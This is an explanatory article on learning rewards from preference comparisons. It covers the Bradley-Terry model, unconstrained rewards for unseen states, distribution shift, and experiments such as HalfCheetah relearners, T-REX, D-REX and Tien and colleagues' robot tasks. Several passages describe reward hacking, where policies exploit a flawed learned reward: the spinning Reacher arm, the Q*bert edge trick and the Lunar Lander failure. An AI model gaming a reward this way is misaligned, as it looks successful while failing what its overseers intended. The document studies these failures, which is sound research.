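# How the mix of trajectories in preference data affects the reward that is learned

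## Learning a reward from compared trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the picture on a game's screen, and takes an *action*, which changes the state. The program's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, and a short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. The sum of these numbers over a trajectory or segment is its *return*, and training changes the policy to increase its average return.

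Most tasks, unlike video games, do not come with a score that can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought preference-based reward learning to deep neural networks, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows what function of the robot's sensor readings would reward exactly that, but people can often tell which of two attempts went better. The method starts from such judgements. A person looks at two segments and marks the better one, which makes one *comparison*. A program then fits a reward function to many comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the fitted function.

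The *true reward* is the reward function that expresses the behaviour people intend, and usually nobody has written it down. The *learned reward* is fitted to the comparisons. To measure the gap between them, researchers often take a task with a known reward, hide that reward from the learner and use it to label the comparisons in place of a person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that this makes experiments fast and lets the experimenter score the final policy on the true reward.

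The learned reward has to give a number to every step the policy might take, including kinds of steps that nobody compared. So the *dataset composition*, meaning the proportions of different kinds of behaviour among the compared segments, affects what the policy does.

### From choices to numbers

To fit a reward to choices one needs a model of how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the returns of two segments. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 is

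P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The probability that the labeller prefers one trajectory to the other depends only on the difference between their returns. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, 2 gives 0.881 and 5 gives 0.993. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Some versions multiply both returns by a constant that represents the labeller's reliability. When the constant is zero, the labeller chooses at random, and as it grows, the labeller's error rate approaches zero.

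The fit then minimises the *cross-entropy loss*. For one comparison, let y be 1 if the person chose segment 1, 0 if they chose segment 2, and one half for a tie. The loss is

−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

which is small when the reward gave a high probability to the choice the person actually made. The program adds this up over all comparisons and adjusts the reward to bring the total down. This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The recipe is old but very much alive. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, still describes it as the standard way to train reward models for language models, where the things compared are whole responses to a prompt, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in production, reports using it.

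In its original form, the method is a loop, which *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) splits into four phases. First, the current policy, initially random, generates trajectories. Second, a person, or a stand-in that uses the true reward, labels pairs of segments from those trajectories. Third, the program fits the reward to all the labels so far. Fourth, reinforcement learning improves the policy against that reward, and the loop repeats. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments were video clips of one to two seconds, and paid labellers took three to five seconds per pair.

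### Three places, one of them missing

A world with three places, A, B and C, is enough to show what can go wrong. At each step the policy chooses a place, and the reward depends only on that place. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C. Segments last two steps, so the segment AA has a return of 2, AB has 1 and BB has 0.

Suppose the dataset contains only AA, AB and BB, with many labels for each pair. People choose AA over BB in 88.1% of cases and AB over BB in 73.1%, as the formula predicts. Let the fitted rewards be a, b and c. Reproducing the labels on AA and BB requires 2a − 2b = 2, and reproducing those on AB and BB requires (a + b) − 2b = 1. Both equations reduce to a − b = 1, so we can set b to 0 and a to 1. With equal numbers of the two comparisons, the average loss is 0.474, compared with 0.693 for a constant reward. The remaining loss comes from noise in the labels,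 which no reward function can remove.

The value c appears in neither equation, so the loss would be 0.474 whether c were −5, 0 or +3. The value it ends up with depends on the fitting procedure, for example on the neural network's starting weights and on which features C shares with A and B. Suppose c ends up at +3. The usual check is a *held-out test*, in which the learned reward is used to predict comparisons that were left out of the fit. If those comparisons come from the same source, they also contain only A and B, so the reward passes with the best possible score.

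The policy then trains on the learned reward, which gives 3 per step for staying in C and 1 per step for staying in A, so the policy goes to C. Over ten steps it collects a learned return of 30 and a true return of −50. Staying in A would have given a true return of 10.

Now add a comparison of BB with BC. The true returns are 0 and −5, so people choose BB 99.3% of the time.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first segment | Prediction with c = +3 | Prediction with c = −5 |
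|---|---|---|---|
| AA with BB | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| AB with BB | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| BB with BC | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.993 |

The new comparison has a loss of about 3.03 when c is +3 and 0.04 when c is −5, so fitting the reward moves c to −5. The policy that maximises the new reward stays in A.

A share of 99.3% means that about one label in 150 goes the other way, and a small dataset may contain no such label. The best fit then pushes c down without limit, unless a penalty on extreme values stops it. The policy still chooses correctly between A and C, since any value of c below 1 sends it to A, but it can choose wrongly when an action has uncertain results. Suppose an action leads to A nine times in ten and to C otherwise, and the alternative is to stay in B. The action is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the policy should take it. With c fitted at −50, the action appears to be worth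 −4.1, and the policy stays in B.

A little noise in the labels is useful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) points out that while labels from someone who never errs show only which of two returns is higher, the error rate of labellers who err in the way Bradley-Terry describes also shows how far apart the returns are.

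With only one unseen place, it is a matter of luck whether the error shows, since c could just as well have come out at −1 and nobody would have noticed. But real tasks have many unseen places, and a policy that maximises reward goes wherever the fitted reward is highest among the places it can reach. If each of 500 unseen places had an independent 1% chance of a fitted reward above A's, the chance that at least one of them beat A would be over 99%. Errors in a neural network are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a reward that is right nearly everywhere may still produce a bad policy.

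### What comparisons leave open

The value of C is one of several things that comparisons may fail to settle, and the others are not all dangerous.

Adding a constant to every reward is usually harmless. Raising a, b and c by 10 raises the return of every two-step segment by 20, so the differences between segments and the predicted probabilities stay the same. The policy does not change either, as long as every trajectory it could take from a given state has the same length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show how this fails in a maze where trajectories can differ in length. With a reward of −1 per step until the exit, the best policy is to leave quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the exit for as long as possible. Both rewards give the same predicted probabilities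 when equal-length segments are compared. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, mainly because when an episode ends reveals information about the goal, but this also prevented the problem with the constant.

The whole dataset shares one constant only if comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that in this case Bradley-Terry scores are unique up to a single added constant, provided that some scores reproduce the choice probabilities. If the items form two connected groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own constant. Bad behaviour in the data therefore helps only if something connects it to the good behaviour. A dataset could contain thousands of segments in C and still leave c open if people had compared those segments only with some even worse place. *ResponseRank*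 (2025) draws a practical conclusion for language models: scores are comparable only between items, or features, that similar comparisons connect.

It is harder to judge how credit should be divided within a segment, because a label applies to the whole segment while the reward function has to assign a number to each step. Suppose there are two more places, D with a true reward of 0 and E with a true reward of 2, which occur in the data only as the segment DE. Comparisons with BB establish that their learned rewards, d and e, sum to 2, but d = 0 and e = 2 fits the data just as well as d = 5 and e = −3. The difference doesn't matter if every policy has to go straight from D to E. But if a policy can stay in D, optimizing it for the second fit will make it stay there forever and earn a true reward of 0.

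Skalse and colleagues showed exactly how much of this ambiguity remains when data are unlimited. They assume a finite world, labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and many labels for every pair of complete trajectories from the possible starting states. Only the reward of transitions that no policy can reach and *potential shaping* then remain free. Potential shaping assigns each state a number and adds to each step's reward the (discounted) number of the state it leads to, minus the number of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, apart from the starting state's number, which must be the same for every starting state. Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore cannot detect the change, and it does not affect which policies are optimal. If people also compare fragments of every length, including single steps and the empty fragment, potential shaping is no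 longer free either, and neither is the constant.

So with exhaustive data, undivided credit doesn't harm a policy that stays in the same environment. As with C, the problem with D and E arises because the dataset lacks a segment the policy can produce, in this case DD.

Reward models for language models are a current example of undivided credit. They read a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but training uses only the score at the last token. Nikulkov measured how often seven such models, trained in the ordinary way, could pick the better of two responses from their scores halfway through. Five of the seven were right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, and the two largest about 60%. At the last token, all seven were right 84% to 94% of the time. Adding a training term that ties the intermediate scores to the final one raised the halfway accuracy to as much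 as 88.9%, with almost no change in the final accuracy, so the first halves contained usable information. Uninformative intermediate scores don't hurt a policy that receives only the final score, but a policy rewarded with the intermediate scores of an ordinary model would be training mostly on noise.

The remaining ambiguity is in the reward's values for states that the data never visits. This is harmless in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, because the data there includes every possible trajectory and so leaves out only states that no policy can reach. A real dataset contains a small fraction of the possible trajectories, so it also leaves the reward unconstrained in states that the policy can reach.

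All of this assumes that the labels follow the formula, and they may not. Knox and colleagues question whether people judge a segment by its summed reward. They describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Summed reward favours the first clip because it leaves out the crash, but most people would presumably favour the second. Knox and colleagues also had paid online workers compare segments from a delivery game. A model based on how far each segment fell short of the best available decisions predicted the workers' choices better than a model based on summed reward.

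Xing studies labellers who notice some differences more easily than others, and shows that the mix of comparisons then affects the learned reward even for items that people did compare. In one example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But the gap between the middle and worst answers is far easier to see, so the log-odds for that pair (the quantity that Bradley-Terry equates with the reward difference) are five times those for each of the other two. No three scores can reproduce these labels. The fit is a compromise that weights each pair by how often it occurs, and when all three pairs are equally common, it ranks the middle answer above the best. By Xing's formula, labelling the best and middle answers against each other three times as often as each of the other pairs would correct the order. The example is invented, but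 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, contain more inconsistencies of this kind than chance would produce. Voters who want different things could also produce them.

### Where the comparisons come from

Whether a gap in the data matters depends on where the policy goes. *Coverage* is how well the data distribution includes the states, actions or responses that a given policy produces, and theorists express it as a number called the coverage coefficient. For example, comparisons of AA, AB and BB cover a policy that stays in A but not one that goes to C. A large dataset can still have poor coverage. Lee and colleagues note that a robot with an untrained policy visits few states and does nothing coherent in them, so early comparisons convey little information no matter how many of them people label.

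*Distribution shift* is the difference between the behaviour on which the reward was fitted and the behaviour of the policy that maximises it. In the example, the reward was fitted on segments in A and B, but the policy produces CC. Training causes this shift by moving the policy towards behaviour with a high learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed more generally that maximising a wrong reward drives the policy away from the data behind that reward, and that the learned return rises while the true return stays low.

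What happens next depends on whether people keep labelling comparisons during training. With *online feedback* they do, and the comparisons show the current policy's behaviour. If the policy went to C, the next batch would include C, and c would fall. With a *fixed dataset*, also called offline data, all the comparisons date from before the policy's training. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from such data, reports that the policy may have to act where the data are sparse, that errors there compound, and that no new data can arrive to correct them.

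Online feedback can also produce a reward that works for the policy trained alongside it but fails for a new one. McKinney and colleagues call the first policy, whose behaviour supplies the comparisons, the *sampler*. A *relearner* starts from random initialisation and trains on the finished, frozen reward. One of their test worlds has an inner and an outer room joined by a small doorway, and the true reward is for staying inside. The sampler mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little of the outer room, and the reward network assigned some places there higher values than any in the inner room. Some new policies computed for this frozen reward did considerably better than their samplers, but almost as many did considerably worse, with a true return near zero. The samplers' own performance did not reveal this problem. McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who needs only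 a working policy for that one world can keep the sampler and discard the reward. But they deny that such a method has learned a reward, and anyone who later wants to train a different policy on it will have to deal with its errors in the outer room.

Researchers hold four views on what the comparisons must contain, or how people must use them, for the policy that maximises the learned reward to behave as intended. The first is that the comparisons should include C from the start, along with the rest of the range from poor behaviour to good. The second is that including C may not be enough, because the learned reward may depend on the wrong property of C, such as its colour, and misjudge the next bad place that has a different colour. The third is that the policy should be free to enter C, as long as people then label what it does there. The fourth is that the comparisons can stay as they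 are if the policy is kept close to A and B.

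## The case for a dataset that spans poor, middling and good behaviour

If people could compare every pair of trajectory segments, nobody would have to choose a mix. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) works out what such exhaustive data would establish. Its model allows for labellers who think ahead, so a person scores a segment by its return plus their own estimate of the reward still to come after it ends. For example, someone who cares only about winning at chess will still prefer a segment in which their side captures the queen, because the capture makes a win more likely.

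Their theorem covers a world with finitely many states and actions, and it has two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses what the person wants in the long run. The second is that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined future may be wrong, but its long-run proportions of states must not depend on where it starts. Under these assumptions, if a reward function together with a set of estimates reproduces all the person's preferences between segments, that reward function also expresses the person's long-run preferences. If every pair of segments, of every finite length, comes up infinitely often, and the person chooses the one they prefer more than half the time, the majority choice shows which segment they prefer in each pair. The data then identify the whole preference relation, and therefore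 a reward function that expresses what the person wants.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, whereas here it is enough for the majority to be right. But the fit has to include the estimates of future reward. If people think ahead and the program fits only summed rewards, as is usual, even unlimited data can produce a wrong reward.

Nobody gets near this limit. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could walk through the outer wall and come out on the opposite side. The fit recovered the same reward from both people, but it took roughly 15,000 comparisons of very short trajectories to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four possible moves per step, the same grid allows about 3 × 10³¹ different sequences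 of 50 steps, so somebody has to decide which pairs go into the dataset.

### Why a new policy needs the bad end

A new policy starts with random movements and has to reach good behaviour through a series of small improvements. At each stage, the learned reward has to score the slightly better behaviour higher.

Suppose a walking robot can move at any whole-number speed from 0 to 10, and the true reward per step equals the speed. All the comparisons come from a well-trained policy, so they cover only speeds 7 to 10, where the learned reward is correct. The comparisons don't constrain the learned reward at lower speeds, so it could be 3 for standing still, 4 for speed 1, 5 for speed 2, and 3 again for speeds 3 to 6. The highest learned reward is still at speed 10, and a policy that already runs at 8 will reach it. A new policy that starts near 0 and improves by small changes will get to speed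 2 and stay there, because speed 3 has a lower learned reward. Comparisons of speed 2 with speed 3, and of the speeds from 3 to 7 with each other, would have prevented this.

In this failure, the learned reward peaks in the right place but the rewards leading up to that peak are wrong, whereas with place C the peak was in the wrong place. Including poor behaviour in the dataset protects against both failures.

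A geometric argument also supports a varied dataset. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and how upright the robot is. The difference between two segments' returns is then the weighted sum of the differences in their features, and a correctly labelled comparison rules out all the weights that would put the wrong segment ahead. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves that if each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in a random direction, ambiguity falls exponentially. By its formula, ten comparisons remove 99.9% of the ambiguity. But comparisons among similar segments don't cut in random directions. If the robot is fully upright in every segment, the difference in uprightness is always zero, so no number of labels can determine its weight. A new policy that often falls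 over early in training may then be rewarded for lying down.

The same paper shows that when the data identify only the best behaviour, a learned reward can, in some environments, make the expert's policy optimal and yet give equal returns to two other policies, one far worse than the other. Ranking a trajectory from each of the three policies removes the tie. The tie would be harmless if the optimiser could find the best policy in one step, so the argument for a broad dataset depends heavily on how policies actually learn.

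### The HalfCheetah experiment

The most direct evidence that a narrow dataset harms new policies comes from McKinney and colleagues. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that must run forwards. Its true reward is essentially forward speed minus a penalty for strong joint movements. A program labelled pairs of 50-step segments by sampling preferences from the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true reward. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds.

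They varied the sampler's total training budget, up to 8 million steps. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so a larger budget only meant more training between batches of 40 comparisons. At each budget they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five relearners on each, for 50 relearners per setting. Samplers and relearners used the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

With larger budgets the samplers did better on the true reward and the relearners did worse.

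McKinney and colleagues then looked at the comparisons from one example run at each of two budgets. The segments from the 8-million-step run were concentrated at high true reward, while those from the 1-million-step run were spread over the whole range. The budget could cause this difference because the sampler in the 8-million-step run trains for 160,000 steps per round, as much as the other sampler gets in eight rounds. That sampler can be running well after a few batches, and nearly all the remaining comparisons then show good running.

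Their explanation is that the reward network overfits to the high-reward region. Most of the loss comes from comparisons between good running and slightly better running, and few comparisons show the transition from bad to good. The network can therefore fit the data closely and still score clumsy movement more or less arbitrarily, but a randomly initialised policy produces only clumsy movement. The sampler avoids this problem because it went through its clumsy stage on earlier versions of the reward, which were fitted to clumsy segments from that stage.

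### What else the longer training changed

McKinney and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and it should stay one for now, because they changed the composition of the data only indirectly, by changing the training length, and other things changed too.

One possible explanation is that the labels are noisier. Two segments from a policy that runs well have similar returns, and if the returns differ by only 0.2, the labeller picks the better one 55% of the time. A dataset of near-ties could therefore give a worse reward even if a spread of quality had no other benefit. A second is that a sampler that settles early on one way of running supplies only segments of that gait, so the data lack other good gaits as well as bad ones. Third, the sampler with the large budget trains for 160,000 steps on a reward fitted to its first 40 comparisons, and may learn behaviour from that poor reward that affects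 everything it does later.

Resampling would isolate the effect of composition. An experimenter could pool segments from many runs at all budgets, sort them by true return, and draw several datasets of 2,000 comparisons that differ only in their proportions of poor, middling and good segments. The labelling rule, the reward network and the relearners' training would stay the same. The most informative version would resample segments from the 8-million-step runs so that their returns had the same distribution as those in the 1-million-step runs. If the relearners' performance recovered, composition would be the cause. A second version would also match the typical difference in return between the two segments in a pair, to separate the effect of breadth from that of label noise.

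The effect also did not appear in the other world McKinney and colleagues tested, a 10-by-10 grid in which the policy starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 in another. With more training, the sampler and the new policies both improved and then levelled off, and the new policies did slightly better than their samplers. The learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, according to EPIC distance (a measure of the difference between two reward functions over a chosen set of transitions), but the drift did no visible harm. McKinney and colleagues suggest that performance can't decline gradually in so small a world, because the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round or explores too little and fails completely.

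I think another reason is the difference in procedure. In HalfCheetah, the relearner started from random movements and improved step by step, while in the grid the program calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward directly.

A policy obtained in this way never passes through a clumsy stage, so a reward that misjudges clumsy behaviour can't hold the policy back unless it scores some bad behaviour highest of all. If this is what happened in the grid, the result is what the argument for breadth would predict. A quick test in HalfCheetah would be to start a policy from the sampler's final weights and train it on the frozen reward. If the policy kept running well, the fault would lie in how the reward scores the behaviour a policy passes through while learning. If it got worse, the fault would lie in what the reward scores highest.

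Results from other robots are mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) also reports training new policies on frozen rewards. On a simulated walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than those trained alongside the reward, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the transitions in the training data. On a four-legged robot, they sometimes did better than the original policies. So a reward learned from narrow data doesn't always fail when used to train new policies, and results from a single robot are weak grounds for generalising.

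### Three ways to get a broad dataset

The simplest way to get trajectories of varied quality is to record them at different stages of a policy's training. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked trajectories. They trained a policy on the true reward, saved a copy (a *checkpoint*) at regular intervals, and recorded one trajectory from each. They ranked the trajectories by true return, cut out pairs of shorter segments, and labelled the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better of each pair. They fitted the reward with the same cross-entropy loss as before, then trained a new policy on it without further labels.

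For three simulated robots they varied how far up the quality range the data reached. The table gives distances travelled.

| Trajectories used | Best of them | New policy on the learned reward | Policy on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
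| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

All of these datasets include the bottom of the range but lack the top. In HalfCheetah, nine very poor trajectories were enough to train a new policy that went almost four times as far as the best of them, though it moved in a fast crawl. With 24 trajectories, the gait was close to the best possible. McKinney and colleagues had plenty of good running in their data and little else, and their new policies did badly. The two experiments suggest that the bottom of the range matters more than the top when a policy is trained from scratch. The comparison is loose, since T-REX averaged five reward networks and added a fixed penalty for strong joint movements. A wider range can also fail. In Ant, the new policy trained with 40 trajectories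 went less than a seventh as far as the best of them.

T-REX also beat the best of its 12 training trajectories in seven of eight Atari games, and more than doubled that trajectory's score in four. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0, while the best trajectory scored 13,235. A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward is good. In Q*bert, the policy scored 32,346 and the best trajectory 800, but the learned reward matched the true one poorly. The policy earned its points through a repeatable trick that no training trajectory contained, getting an enemy to jump off the edge.

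The ranking can be easy to obtain. When Brown and colleagues ranked the robots' trajectories by when the checkpoint that produced each one was saved, assuming that later ones were better, T-REX did about as well as with the true ranking in most cases. They also had paid workers compare the Atari trajectories. The workers' majority choices agreed with the true ranking on at most 88% of the pairs in any game, but T-REX still beat the best trajectory in five of the eight games.

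If only good or fairly good trajectories are available, an experimenter can make bad ones. D-REX, a method by Brown, Goo and Niekum, does this by training a policy to imitate the available trajectories, then replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting trajectories by noise, with the least noisy on top, so no person has to compare them. The robot experiments used 20 noise levels with five trajectories each. Policies trained on the rewards learned from these rankings beat the best original trajectory in eight of nine tasks, with Pong as the exception.

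D-REX depends on behaviour getting steadily worse as noise increases. This was nearly true on average in the tasks that Brown, Goo and Niekum tried, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that it may not hold in more complex ones. The paper adds that both T-REX and D-REX are vulnerable to distribution shift because they fix the reward before training the policy. Adding noise also produces clumsy versions of a single policy, while a policy that maximises a faulty reward may fail without being clumsy.

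A third recipe is to search for those failures. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that learns a model of how the world responds to actions, uses it to generate trajectories, and asks a person to label them before any policy carries them out. It generates four kinds of trajectory: those on which several reward networks disagree, those with high predicted reward (some of which will turn out to be bad), those with low predicted reward, and those unlike anything labelled so far.

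In one test by Reddy and colleagues, a policy had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during reward learning and near the trap afterwards. Their method learned rewards from invented trajectories. These rewards classified every unsafe state correctly, and the final policy never entered the trap. Two other methods collected trajectories in the training world, one by taking random actions and the other by following a policy that maximised the current reward. These trajectories hardly ever reached the trap, so nobody labelled it, and the final policies failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour their method, but it also beat both alternatives in a car-racing game where the starting point didn't change, mainly because the alternatives produced trajectories that resembled one another and seldom left the road.

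The method also beat random sampling from the learned model in the racing game and needed fewer labels in the navigation task, so choosing varied behaviour deliberately worked better than leaving the variety to chance. However, the labellers were simulated, and they marked single steps as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing segments. The method also needs a usable model of the world, including the parts where things go wrong.

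### Experiments on the mix since 2025

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test that uses comparisons. It trains reward models for robots on video. The network has one output that predicts how far a task has progressed, which serves as the reward, and another that predicts which of two videos shows the better attempt. The comparisons therefore affect the reward only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share.

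In a simulated set of household tasks, Liang and colleagues first trained this network on 1,709 successful trajectories, with bad examples made by playing videos backwards or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Then they added 1,929 failed trajectories. On tasks the network had not seen, agreement between the predicted and true ranking of trajectories rose from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The average gap in final reward between successful and failed trajectories rose from 0.22 to 0.46. New policies also learned faster with the reward from the larger dataset in both tasks tested.

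This is good evidence that failures help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the mix, because adding them more than doubled the dataset. The failures in both the training and test sets were made by replaying successful trajectories with noise added to the actions, which probably exaggerates the benefit. On new recordings from three universities, failed trajectories also helped a version trained on much more data, but by less, raising its ranking score from 0.54 to 0.64.

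*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) comes closer to the control that the HalfCheetah experiment lacks, though it trains models to predict what a robot's actions will lead to rather than learning a reward. Two datasets shared the same 200 expert demonstrations, and each added 1,000 trajectories from a saved policy, failures included. One dataset used an earlier checkpoint with more varied behaviour, and the other used the final checkpoint. The data from the earlier checkpoint gave lower prediction errors on both tasks, at every distance into the future. Since the datasets were the same size, the improvement came from breadth. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with comparisons and relearners.

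The labels on failures matter as well as the number of failures. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected 124,354 robot trajectories, 69% of them failures. They trained two reward models on a subset with detailed labels, one that predicted only progress and success and one that also predicted what had gone wrong. Policies trained with penalties for the predicted failures succeeded 50.6% of the time on average over five tasks, compared with about 40% for policies trained with the simpler reward. The model that also predicted failures was slightly worse at predicting progress on held-out trajectories. Since both models saw the same mix of trajectories, the higher success rate came from the extra labels and the penalties.

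When labels are limited, including poor attempts in a dataset has a drawback, because labels spent on comparing two poor attempts can't be used to compare a good attempt with a better one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that when most trajectories are nearly random, the data barely include states near the goal. For each task, it uses 400 trajectories from a good policy with varying noise, 100 random ones, 100 from a good policy in a differently initialised environment and 100 from a policy for some other task. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) finds that expert data are also too narrow, because expert trajectories resemble each other. It has the expert switch to random actions once the task is solved, and back again when the task comes undone, but the dataset still has too many samples from the start and end of the task. The checkpoint method,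 which collects data at different stages of training, is also used with language models. *CodeScaler* (2026) builds comparisons of computer programs from the answers a model gave during its training, because these range widely in quality.

The case for including very poor behaviour is strongest when the policy starts with random movements, like the relearners in HalfCheetah. But many robot policies now start from a pretrained model. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues raised a robot policy's success rate from 20% to 85% by training it on their learned reward. Comparisons between two sets of random movements are of little use to a policy that already succeeds 20% of the time. It needs a reward that distinguishes a secure grasp from one that is about to slip, and picking up the right object from picking up the wrong one.

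## The case that breadth fails when a wrong feature predicts the preferences

Suppose a robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in every comparison the larger cube is red. People always choose the attempt that lifts the larger cube. A reward for lifting large things fits these choices, but so does a reward for lifting red things. Adding clumsier attempts to the data doesn't show which reward is right as long as the larger cube is always red.

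*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports this experiment in simulation. The learned reward picked the right attempt in 98% of new comparisons with the usual colours, but in only 54% after the experimenters swapped the colours. The accuracy of a network that took camera images as input fell from 83% to 17%, so its choices depended mostly on colour.

Colour is a *distractor feature*, one that the true reward doesn't depend on, and its link with the labels is a *spurious correlation*. On the second view, a dataset can range from random to expert behaviour and still be full of such correlations, because many things change together as a policy improves. A better robot arm gets closer to its target, but it may also move faster and hold its joints at different angles, so all of these predict the labels. The geometric argument for varied data depends on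 comparisons cutting the space of possible weights in random directions. If size and colour always differ by the same amount, every comparison cuts in the same direction, and adding more comparisons still determines only the sum of the two weights.

### Three robots and data of every quality

The main evidence comes from Tien and colleagues, who used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

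For each task they trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded it while randomly replacing its actions with random ones, at a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The trajectories therefore ranged from expert to completely random, as the first view recommends. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 or 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. They labelled these without errors, using the true reward, and gave the reward network all the information that the true reward depends on. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs.

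| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 0.939 | 0.040 | 0.827 |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 0.962 | 0.053 | 0.827 |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 780 | 0.891 | 0.057 | 0.990 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 0.960 | 0.437 | 0.990 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 0.869 | 0.000 | 0.970 |
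| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 0.918 | 0.003 | 0.970 |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where the learned reward predicts held-out preferences well, but a policy that maximises it does badly on the true reward. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward learned from the largest dataset had a test accuracy of 0.943, but the policy trained on it had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward.

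The optimiser found behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward, so poor optimisation doesn't explain these results. With the largest Reacher dataset, the failed policy had a learned return of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. In Feeding the figures were 277 and 124, and in Itch Scratching they were 16.6 and 10.3.

The test accuracies are less impressive than they look, partly because the data are so broad. The test used all 1,770 pairs among 60 new trajectories. If the trajectories were spread evenly over the six noise levels, 1,500 of the pairs would compare different levels, and it's usually easy to tell an expert from a flailing robot. Breadth can therefore make the held-out test easier without making the reward safer to maximise.

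The labels also contained no errors, so the true reward would have scored 1.000. Even with the largest datasets, the learned rewards mispredicted between 2% and 7% of the test labels, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the wrong features, but too little to change the fit.

### The spinning arm, the spoon and the itch

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both. Fast rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network learned a small positive weight on rotation speed.

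Even a small weight on a wrong feature can be enough to mislead a policy. Suppose the learned reward adds 0.01 per unit of speed, and speeds in the data stay below 10. Speed then adds less than 0.1 per step and hardly affects any prediction, but a policy that spins at a speed of 1,000 gets 10 per step from it. The network also had the wrong sign for one part of the distance to the target, and it rewarded effort in one of the joints instead of penalising it.

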